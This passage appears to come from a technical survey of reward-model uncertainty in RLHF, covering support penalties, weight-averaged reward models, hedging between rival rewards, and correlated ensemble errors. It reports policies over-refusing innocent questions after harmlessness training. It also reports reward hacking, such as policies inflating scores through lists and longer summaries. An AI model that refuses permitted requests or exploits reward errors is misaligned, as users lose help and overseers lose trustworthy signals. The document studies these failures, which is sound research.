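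In experiments, this did separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. The experimenters paired responses produced during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the reward model and a gold model ranked the same one higher. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, and on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

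The penalty acts on the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow if the policy writes a given token next. Training updates this estimate as usual for supported tokens. For unsupported tokens, it sets the estimate to the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid them. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, its value estimates are the same as they would be without the penalty. In theory, training then converges to the best policy that stays within the data.

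If the reward model was right, keeping the policy within the data gives up less than a KL penalty does, because the policy can move any distance from the reference policy within that limit. It still excludes every good response that contains something new. One rejected token excludes the whole response, so longer responses are more likely to be wrongly excluded. If the test wrongly rejected one good token in 1,000, it would reject 39% of good 500-token responses.

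The method protects only against extrapolation errors. The reward model still disagrees with the gold model on about a quarter of supported pairs, and the policy can exploit those errors without penalty. The support penalty doesn't catch consistent mistakes by annotators, because the responses they overrate are in the data. It also doesn't help a developer choose between rival values, since a response can be typical of the data and still be too long.

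### Averaging the reward models' weights

Regularisation can also make the reward itself harder to exploit. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) combines several reward models into one by averaging their corresponding parameters (the numbers inside each network) instead of their scores. Scoring a response then takes one pass through a network, however many models were combined. According to Liu and colleagues, averaging the parameters smooths out errors peculiar to individual models, and tests on held-out data showed less reward hacking.

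For reward models that differ only in their last layer, like the ten heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores, because the last layer is linear. If the models also differ in earlier layers, the results can differ. Two networks might compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters could then produce a useless network. The models therefore need to start from the same pretrained network and stay fairly close to it, which also makes them more likely to share errors.

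Weight averaging protects against the errors of individual training runs. If one of the original models is right, averaging dilutes its scores with the others' mistakes, as averaging the scores would. It works poorly for rival specifications, because merging a model that rewards thoroughness with one that rewards brevity produces a single compromise score that hides their disagreement.

Merging the reward models also removes the disagreement that the pessimistic rules depend on. The merged model gives each response only one score, so the developer can't take a minimum or subtract a variance. A developer who keeps the original models can still score a small sample of responses with them during training and check whether their disagreement is growing.

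## What hedging costs, and how agreement between candidates changes it

How much performance a developer gives up by hedging depends on the policy used for comparison. The strictest comparison is with a policy trained only on the correct candidate, measured by how much lower the hedged policy scores on that candidate. Developers can't deliberately choose that policy because nobody knows which candidate is correct. They could realistically train on the candidate most likely to be correct, so it also matters whether the hedged policy does better on average than a policy trained that way. Hedging may also use extra compute that could have gone toward a longer training run or a better reward model.

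In the example with responses A, B and C, the hedge B scores 3 points less than a policy trained on the right candidate. But if the credence in candidate 1 is 0.55, B's expected score is still 0.6 points higher than the expected score from committing to candidate 1.

These figures depend on which responses exist. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the score correlation alone is enough to predict the loss from hedging. This correlation measures how much two candidates agree about which of the reference policy's responses are better.

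### Two candidates and one correlation

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a formula for how training on one reward changes another. The optimal policy for reward r, with a KL penalty of weight β, multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. The resulting change in the mean of another reward r′ is the covariance between r′ and this factor over the reference policy's responses. This is because the factor averages 1 over those responses, so the covariance equals the reweighted mean of r′ minus its original mean.

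If r and r′ are jointly normal, the reweighting shifts their means and leaves their spreads and correlation unchanged. The gain on r′ becomes Cov(r, r′)/β, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is Var(r)/(2β²). Fixing the divergence at K and eliminating β gives

gain on r′ = √(2K) · corr(r, r′)

for a reward r′ with a standard deviation of 1.

Now let two candidates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and measure gains in units of √(2K). Committing to the right candidate gains 1, and committing to the wrong one gains ρ. The equally weighted average has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, which is also its covariance with each candidate. Its correlation with each candidate, and therefore the hedged policy's gain whichever is right, is

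g = √((1 + ρ)/2)

| Correlation ρ | Commit to the wrong candidate | Commit, average at equal credences | Hedge, either way | Hedge's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedging gives up 1 − g of the attainable gain, and this loss grows steadily as the candidates come into conflict. At equal credences, committing to one candidate gains (1 + ρ)/2 on average, which is g², so hedging is ahead by g − g². This advantage is zero when the candidates agree completely, because there is nothing to hedge, and also when they are exact opposites, because their average is then the same for every response and training has nothing to increase. The advantage peaks at g = 0.5, where hedging gives up half of the attainable gain but still gains twice as much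 on average as committing.

A small hedge gives up little of the gain on candidate 1. If the candidates are uncorrelated, a policy can keep 98% of that gain and raise its gain on candidate 2 from 0 to 0.17. Most of the loss on candidate 1 comes from hedging further, until the policy treats the candidates equally. Maximin and minimax regret both treat them equally here, because the candidates have the same spread and the same best attainable gain, so both methods also gain g on each candidate.

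The hedged policy could make up its shortfall by moving further from the reference policy. This would take 1/g² times the KL divergence, which is twice as much for uncorrelated candidates and four times as much at ρ = −0.5. The extra divergence would also give the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward models.

### More candidates and unequal credences

With k candidates, each pair having correlation ρ, equal weights give a gain of g = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) on each candidate. Adding uncorrelated candidates lowers this gain quickly, from 0.71 with two to 0.32 with ten. At ρ = 0.5, ten candidates still leave a gain of 0.74, and adding more never lowers it below about 0.71. Committing to one candidate when all are equally likely to be right still gains g² on average, so with ten uncorrelated candidates, hedging gains 0.32 and committing averages 0.1.

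Unequal credences reduce the advantage quickly. The table compares committing to candidate 1 with training on the credence-weighted average, at the same KL divergence.

| Credence in candidate 1 | ρ | Weighted average, candidate 1 right | Weighted average, candidate 2 right | Weighted average, expected gain | Commit, expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
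| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.99 | −0.41 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With a credence of 0.9 in candidate 1, the weighted average gives up almost no gain if candidate 1 is right, but offers little protection if candidate 2 is right. A developer who wants more protection can ignore the credences and weight the candidates equally. If the candidates are uncorrelated, this guarantees a gain of 0.71 whichever candidate is right, but lowers the expected gain from 0.91 to 0.71.

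In two of the rows, the trained policy scores lower on candidate 2 than the reference policy does. This happens when the credence in candidate 2 is below −ρ/(1 − ρ), which is one third at ρ = −0.5 and one half for exact opposites (ρ = −1). If the correlation is zero or positive and the scores are normally distributed, any credence above zero prevents this.

### A fixed penalty instead of a fixed distance

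Developers often fix the penalty weight β and let the KL divergence vary. Committing to one candidate then yields a gain of 1/β on that candidate and ρ/β on the other. Averaging the two candidates yields a gain of (1 + ρ)/(2β) on each. This equals the expected gain from committing when both candidates are equally likely to be right, so hedging seems to lose its advantage.

The hedged policy also moves less from the reference policy. Where the candidates disagree, their scores partly cancel, so the average varies less between responses and the same β restricts the policy more. Its KL divergence is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of the committed policy, or half as large for uncorrelated candidates. Multiplying β by g makes the divergences equal and restores the advantage in the first table. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the target KL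 divergence at 0.1, instead of fixing β, when it compares weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) make a related correction in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, where they train one policy to follow whatever reward weights the prompt states, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. To the extent that the policy ignores the stated weights, it is in effect trained on an average of the M rewards. They show that dividing β by M then gives each reward the same influence as it would have if the policy were trained on it alone.

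For two rewards, the correction amounts to training on their sum instead of their average. The KL divergence becomes 2(1 + ρ) times that of a committed policy, so the two are equal only when ρ = −0.5. Lee and colleagues saw gains when they tried the correction, but they had also doubled or tripled the target divergence, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement.

### Estimating the cost before training

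A developer needs no human labels to compare two candidate reward models, because both can score as many responses as the developer wants to generate. Liu and colleagues' estimate, by contrast, requires some true rewards.

The correlation between candidates has to be measured across responses to the same prompt, since training can change the response but not the prompt. Suppose one candidate scores two responses to a prompt 5 and 4, while the other scores them 4 and 5. For two responses to a second prompt, the first candidate gives 1 and 0, and the other gives 0 and 1. The correlation is 0.88 over all four responses but -1 within each prompt. The absolute level of the scores is arbitrary for reward models trained on comparisons, so the 0.88 may be meaningless.

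*Theoretical Limits* also turns its covariance formula into an estimator that does not assume normal scores. Developers generate responses from the reference policy, weight each by exp(r/β), and subtract the plain average of r′ from its weighted average. If r is the average of the candidates and r′ is one of them, the result predicts how much hedging would raise that candidate's score. Fewer than a thousand responses per prompt were typically enough in the paper's experiments, but small values of β require more because a few high-scoring responses then carry most of the weight.

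The prediction assumes optimal training, which real training may not reach. In the same experiments, best-of-n selection came close to the optimum at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. A measured drop in performance from hedging can therefore be due to poor optimisation as well as conflict between the candidates.

### How strongly common rewards conflict

Lee and colleagues measured how much pairs of reward models agree on responses from a model trained on neither. They used two conversation datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. The table gives the rank correlation and the share of response pairs that both reward models put in the same order, where 50% would be chance. The last two columns give the values that jointly normal scores with that rank correlation would imply.

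| Rewards | Dataset | Rank correlation | Same order, measured | Same order, if normal | Hedge's gain g, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | HH-RLHF | −0.65 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 0.41 |
| Harmless, helpful | BeaverTails | −0.66 | 26.1% | 26.4% | 0.40 |
| Humorous, helpful | BeaverTails | −0.43 | 35.6% | 35.2% | 0.53 |
| Humorous, helpful | HH-RLHF | −0.35 | 38.3% | 38.1% | 0.56 |
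| Good summary, faithful | Reddit | −0.19 | 43.6% | 43.6% | 0.63 |

The measured and predicted shares are very close, which supports the normal model for ordinary responses. This match is weak evidence about extreme scores, which are rare in such a sample and matter most under heavy optimisation.

If these rewards were rival candidates, hedging would lose 37% to 60% of the attainable gain. Its benefit would also be close to the maximum, because g − g² lies between 0.23 and 0.25 for all five pairs.

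The correlations are an imperfect measure of how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, for two reasons. They seem to pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect differences between the prompts. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from errors in a reward model. On HH-RLHF, policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. Refusing an innocent question is unhelpful, so rewarding the refusal makes the two values look more opposed than they are.

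Lee and colleagues describe the summarisation rewards as nearly independent and say this leaves little trade-off between them. When they replaced the summary reward model with another, which left the correlation between the rewards much the same, their policy gave almost identical summaries whatever weights the prompt stated. Separate policies trained for each weighting also differed only slightly. But independence alone doesn't explain these results, because in the normal model uncorrelated rewards leave a large trade-off at a fixed KL divergence, since optimising one does nothing to raise the other. The trade-off would disappear if training could bring both rewards close to their highest attainable values, or if training hardly changed one of them. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

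### What hedging between helpfulness and harmlessness cost

The results in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allow a direct comparison between committing to one reward and hedging across two. The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and trained it with PPO on a helpfulness reward alone, on a harmlessness reward alone, and on both in several ways. Their method, GAPO, calculates the parameter change that would improve each reward, scales the two changes to a similar size, and searches for a combination that improves both.

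The table shows average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. The last two columns give each policy's gain over the initial model as a fraction of the gain from training on that reward alone.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of helpfulness gain | Share of harmlessness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 1 | −1.20 |
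| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −1.33 | 1 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The best hedge lost 28% of the attainable gain in helpfulness and 46% of the attainable gain in harmlessness. Training on only the wrong reward was far worse than not training at all. The policy trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, and the one trained only for helpfulness cut the share of harmless responses from 69% to 39%.

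Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness were rival candidates and the fractions in the table measured their value fairly. If a developer gave them equal credence, committing to either one would have a negative expected gain, while GAPO would have an expected gain of 0.63. Committing would have the higher expected gain only if the developer had a credence of at least 86% in helpfulness or 82% in harmlessness.

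The normal model doesn't fit these figures. At equal KL divergence, it never predicts a loss greater than 1 from committing to the wrong candidate, and at a loss of 1 it predicts no gain from hedging. The policies may have moved different distances, since Li and colleagues don't match their KL divergences. Real responses also plausibly include better compromises than a normal distribution would. For example, a careful answer to a risky question can be both useful and safe, but training on either reward alone doesn't particularly favor such an answer.

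The method of hedging also matters. Safe RLHF, which raises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, did not make the model more harmless. Li and colleagues suspect that the initial model already nearly met the limit, so the harmlessness reward soon lost its weight in training.

These scores come from the same reward models that the policies were trained on, so they can't be used to detect overoptimisation. The figures also change with the prompts. On HH-RLHF, which the policies weren't trained on, GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness and the policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44. Hedging therefore appeared to improve helpfulness there, which would be impossible if the helpfulness-only policy were optimal for those prompts.

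*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Qwen and Gemma models, though it has no separate policies for each reward as a baseline. Methods that aimed for the highest harmlessness typically lost a lot of helpfulness, while the paper's own method was slightly less harmless but substantially more helpful. This resembles the first step in the normal model, where a small sacrifice on one candidate brings a much larger gain on the other.

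### The cost in compute

Training on a weighted sum takes a single run, so the main extra computation is scoring every response with every reward model. Lee and colleagues used small reward models with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and judging by their training times, the extra computation seems to have been negligible. Eleven policies, each trained for a different weighting, took 101.94 hours on an A100 processor, or about 9.3 hours each. Their single policy for all weightings took 8.95 hours and did at least as well as the separate policies.

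If a policy accepts the candidates' weights in its prompt, a developer who learns after training which candidate is right can change the weights without retraining, and users can set them to match their own preferences. This avoids much of the loss from hedging, but a developer who remains uncertain still has to choose the weights.

A less attractive option is to train a separate policy on each reward and then merge the policies by averaging their parameters in the desired proportions. Lee and colleagues needed 18.53 hours to train two such policies, twice as long as training once on the weighted sum. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the merged policies also performed worse across the whole range of trade-offs than policies trained on weighted sums.

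Some hedges help only with extra compute during use. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment* trains policies to give varied responses that balance helpfulness and harmlessness differently. When users received a single response, these policies did no better than policies trained in the ordinary way on a weighted sum of the rewards, but they did better when best-of-n selection chose among several responses.

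### When the correlation doesn't last

Reweighting a normal distribution leaves its correlations unchanged, so under the normal model, two candidates agree as much on the trained policy's responses as they did at the start. Developers can check this by measuring the correlation again during training. If it has fallen, the earlier estimate of the cost of hedging is too low.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) gives an example in which the starting correlation between two scores was a poor guide to how they traded off after training. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts through simulated tools, for instance by deleting files to free up disk space. Safety and helpfulness were each scored from 0 to 3. In 3,888 attempts by 27 models, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). Plaut then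 trained four models with direct preference optimisation, on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, and on both together. The average scores of the resulting models fell close to a straight line (R² = 0.77), with safer models being less helpful.

Policies trained for different rewards would show a negative relation even if the rewards were independent, so the one between these trained models is expected. It is surprising, however, that training on both scores together produced another point on the same line, because the normal model with ρ = 0 predicts a point well beyond it, with 71% of each gain. When the points lie on a straight line, hedging gives no more expected reward than picking a candidate at random.

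The data contained good compromises. A model could gather information first and then offer the user clear options, which usually scored perfectly for safety and highly for helpfulness. The training pairs favoured such behaviour, because Plaut kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least 2 points, so the preferred attempt was at least a point better on both safety and helpfulness. Training still did not produce this compromise. Plaut notes that methods designed for several objectives might do better. The low starting correlation was also calculated for a mixture of 27 models, and might have been different for each of the four models' own attempts.

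Training on one reward after another isn't a substitute for hedging. Plaut's models, trained first for safety and then for helpfulness, kept 84% of the safety gain, so the order of training largely determined which reward had more influence on them.

Sometimes no good compromise exists, as in the corridor example when the middle square scores only 0.4 under each candidate. The normal model doesn't cover such cases, because it always includes some responses that score moderately well under both candidates, unless the candidates are exact opposites.

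### Rare but grave conflicts

Two candidates can agree on nearly every response and still conflict on the ones that matter most. Suppose they give 999 in every 1,000 responses identical scores, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining response is risky, and candidate 1 scores it 5 while candidate 2 scores it −10. The correlation between their scores is 0.89, so the normal model predicts that hedging is hardly necessary. The table shows what happens when the developer commits to candidate 1.

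| β | Share of risky responses | Result on candidate 1 | Result on candidate 2 | Equal-weight average, result on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8% | 1.33 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4.25 | −6.99 | 2.00 |

At β = 2, the policies differ little. At β = 0.5, the normal model predicts that the committed policy will score 1.90 on candidate 2, but it scores −6.99. Hedging at this β lowers the score by 2.25 points if candidate 1 is right and raises it by about 9 points if candidate 2 is right. A high correlation between two candidates therefore doesn't guarantee that the choice between them is harmless, and a sample may include no cases where they conflict, just as it could include none of the padded summaries.

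Averaging avoids the risky responses in this example because candidate 2's score is so low. At β = 0.5, a system trained on the weighted average still produces them 13% of the time if the credence in candidate 2 is 10%, and 40% of the time if it is 5%.

Lee and colleagues prove a lemma about averages that shows the same weakness. They apply it to weightings on which a policy does badly, but the arithmetic also applies to prompts. If one policy is 0.1 points better than another on ordinary prompts and 0.1 points worse on grave ones, it has the higher average whenever fewer than half the prompts are grave. Even if it is a full point worse on the grave prompts, it still has the higher average when fewer than one in eleven are grave.

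This is reasonable if the scores reflect how much is at stake. Scores learned from comparisons often don't, because their scale depends on how noisy the annotators' choices are, so a rude answer can lose as many points as a dangerous one. A developer worried about rare disasters can't rely on the average to give them enough weight, and may do better with a separate limit on them or a rule that rejects a response if any candidate scores it too low.

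### Candidates fitted to the same data

Demski's warning that an average can sacrifice the right reward describes the worst case. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski also expects plausible candidates to overlap with the right one, because they are considered plausible for matching what people say or do. If candidates learned from the same data largely agree, as Demski suggested to Armstrong, it should be fairly hard for an AI system to fail some completely while satisfying the others. Demski thought this was a promising direction but probably not enough alone.

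In the normal model, a hedge can score worse than the reference policy on a low-credence candidate only if that candidate is negatively correlated with another, and data can limit how negative the correlation is. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. The same algebra gives a slightly better bound of √(1 − ε). Two candidates that both meet this condition therefore have a correlation of at least 1 − 2ε with each other. If ε is 10%, their correlation is at least 0.8, and an equal hedge between them keeps at least about 95% of the gain from committing to either.

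The guarantee covers only behaviour on which the errors are small, and heavy optimisation tends to push the system towards other behaviour. The argument also assumes that the candidates are trained to predict the same target. If one reward model is trained to predict which summary is more complete and another to predict which is briefer, their rewards could be strongly negatively correlated even if they use the same summaries, because the labels differ.

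Where the guarantee does hold, hedging can prevent only a small loss. When the candidates have a correlation of 0.8, committing to the wrong one still gains 0.8, and hedging raises this only to 0.95.

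## When the candidates share the same errors

Suppose we add a fourth response, F, to A, B and C in the earlier example. F is confident, well organised and factually wrong. It deserves 0 from both candidate reward models, but both give it 8. The compromise, B, scores 6 on both. F therefore has a higher average and a higher minimum than B, and a penalty on disagreement doesn't lower its score because the candidates agree. Averaging, the variance rule, maximin and minimax regret all lead the policy to F.

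Training on several candidate reward models protects against an error only if some of the candidates avoid it. The correlation between their scores can't show whether any do, because two candidates can agree by making the same error. Error correlation measures how much their scores tend to differ from the true reward in the same direction on the same responses.

The two are easy to confuse. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error that has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. If V is the variance of true quality and ρ now stands for the error correlation, the score correlation is

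(V + ρ) / (V + 1)

This correlation equals 0.75 if V = 3 and the errors are independent. It also equals 0.75 if V = 1 and ρ = 0.5, or if V = 0 and ρ = 0.75. In the last case, the responses are all equally good, so all the variation in the scores is error. Rival specifications can share errors even when their scores are negatively correlated. For example, the two candidates above oppose each other on A and C but make the same mistake on F. This might happen if both reward models came from the same pretrained model or learned from the same annotators.

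### How many models an ensemble is worth

Take J reward models with one target. Each has errors of variance σ², and each pair has error correlation ρ. The square of the summed error contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so dividing by J² gives the variance of the averaged error:

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.6σ². Five models with independent errors would bring it down to 0.2σ². The number of independent models that would do as well as the ensemble is its effective size,

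J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is about 1.7 here. As J grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of models is worth more than two.

| Error correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

### What disagreement leaves out

Several of the rules in earlier sections treat disagreement between models as a sign of error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors it can reveal. Once the developer has removed each model's arbitrary offset for each prompt, the expected variance between the models' scores for a response is

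σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

In the example with five models, the disagreement is 0.4σ² and the averaged error has a variance of 0.6σ². The two always add up to σ², so disagreement measures exactly the part of the error that averaging removes.

Shared errors can make the better of two ensembles look worse when they are judged by how much their models disagree. Suppose the five models in one ensemble have a shared error of variance 1 and independent errors of variance 0.1, while the five in another have only independent errors of variance 1. The models in the second ensemble disagree ten times as much (a variance of 0.8 against 0.08), but the error of their average has about a fifth of the variance (0.2 against 1.02).

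Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If five models all score a response at about 3, its quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with every model overrating it by 2. Adding an amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

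Pessimistic rules don't correct errors that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by 2 points, then its mean score, minimum, every quantile, worst-tail average and entropic value all rise by 2, and its variance doesn't change. The veto argument holds only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and a developer can't check this by looking at the ensemble.

Collecting more comparisons where the reward models disagree has the same weakness, because those labels mainly address errors that averaging already reduces. Afrin and Shihab selected prompts this way for direct preference optimisation, over three training runs. A held-out reward model scored the resulting policies 0.023 higher than policies trained on randomly selected prompts, but the interval, from −0.023 to 0.069, is too wide to show whether the selection helped.

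### How search exploits the remaining error

Afrin and Shihab next bound the damage when best-of-n selection picks from K responses by their average score. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from an offset common to all responses to the prompt, the selected response's score then exceeds its true quality on average by at most

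√(2v log K)

This holds because the selected response's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. For any t > 0, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and minimizing this over t gives the formula, √(2v log K). The average loss in true quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice this bound.

For K = 32 and σ = 1, the bound is 2.63 for one model, 2.04 for five models with ρ = 0.5, and 1.18 for five independent models. Because the bound depends on K through its logarithm, an ensemble of effective size m has the same bound for a search over K^m responses as a single model has for a search over K. The bound therefore reaches 2.63 at about 320 responses for the five correlated models, at 1,024 for an unlimited number of models with the same correlation, and at more than 33 million for five independent models.

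These are comparisons of upper bounds, which can be loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors and 120 combinations of settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The assumption about tails also excludes the heavy-tailed errors that make a KL penalty fail. The bound extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if, given the search's full history, the averaged error stays centred on zero with the same limit on its tails. Repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the reward models overrate.

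### Five reward models and an answer key

Afrin and Shihab ran a test with five real reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key to check responses against. Three of the reward models came from one family (DeBERTa), and the other two were built on Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and only 3% of its answers were correct.

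Using all five models raised the share of correct selections by 0.028 over the average single model (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more of the 120 test problems. The ensemble had a clearer effect on inflated scores, reducing the overstatement in the selected answers' scores by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

No rule for combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean, which selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and a weighting based on the models' error covariance were each right on 13. CARE, a method designed to model the influences that judges share, was right on 11, and the single model that had done best on other problems was right on 9. A perfect selector would have been right on 44. With so few correct answers, one task and one small generator, the audit could have missed a substantial difference between the rules.

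An earlier run directly estimated the effective size of an ensemble of four reward models from three families at about 1.5 independent models. Compared with a single model, the ensemble reduced overstatement by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%, respectively. The run tested only one ensemble of four, so the results partly depend on which models were in it.

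The estimate of 1.5 is also in question because the run used another reward model to measure true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the measuring model look exactly like errors that the whole ensemble shares. For example, if five models have independent errors of variance 1 and the measuring model has independent errors of variance 0.5, the five models' errors appear to have a correlation of 1/3 instead of 0, and the ensemble appears to have an effective size of 2.1 instead of 5. If the measuring model shares the ensemble's faults, it counts those faults as quality, and the ensemble's errors look less correlated than they are. The same caution applies to every experiment that uses a gold reward model.

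### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* contains a more hopeful result. Suppose n reward models are drawn independently from a distribution whose average is the true reward, and all the rewards are bounded. If a policy is trained optimally on the mean of these models, its expected shortfall from the highest true reward that the objective allows shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2) as n grows.

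The proof first shows that the shortfall is at most a constant times the training reward's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The constant depends on β and on how much the true reward varies. The second step uses the fact that averaging n independent, unbiased models divides this error by √n, so averaging a hundred models divides it by ten. This step fails when the models' errors are correlated.

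| Number of models | Error of the average, ρ = 0 | Error of the average, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

(Errors are in units of a single model's error.)

A developer can meet the independence condition by training repeatedly with new random seeds, but the reward models can still be biased, which violates the theorem's other condition. All the runs use the same comparisons and usually the same pretrained model, so their average score may not match the true reward, however many runs there are. If such runs overrate lists by half a point on average, the mean of a million runs will too. The theorem then guarantees convergence to the best policy for the biased reward. The paper acknowledges that it assumes unbiased reward models and leaves systematic bias to future work.

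### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

*Helping or Herding?* offers the most direct evidence of how much error such runs share in practice, because its experiments varied pretraining and fine-tuning separately. The researchers pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble contains five reward models from one pretraining run, and a pretraining ensemble contains one from each of the five runs.

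The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more clearly when used to select summaries. When a 770-million-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.79 to 2.91. Models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.74 on average, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The gain was therefore 92% as large when scored by same-run models and 74% as large when scored by the others. A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members share a pretraining run, would miss most of the inflation that a pretraining ensemble can detect.

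The next table shows how often the selected response beat an ordinary response from the initial policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. Both kinds of ensemble used the mean score. Each response was selected from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
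| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles beat fine-tuning ensembles by one to four points in every row of the table. But a single larger model is a strong alternative to an ensemble. Five models of 770 million parameters take up more memory than one of 3 billion, and they did about equally well on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on dialogue. Five of the smallest models did much worse on summaries than one of the middle size. How the scores were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble, and taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it.

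Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for the summarisation policies trained this way, at two weights of the KL penalty.

| Reward model size | β | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
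| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At the smallest size, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 led to overoptimisation with all three kinds of reward. At the middle size, the pretraining ensemble still improved while the other two got worse. At the largest size, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well at these settings. On a third task, training summaries to be factually consistent with their source, ensembles helped only slightly, and varying the pretraining made little difference.

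The larger T5 reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. The experimenters therefore also used PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. Its judgments also favoured ensembles over single models. But they showed overoptimisation that the T5 model's scores had not, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the initial one.

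### Faults that every member shared

The experimenters then looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from the comparison data.

- In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
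- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

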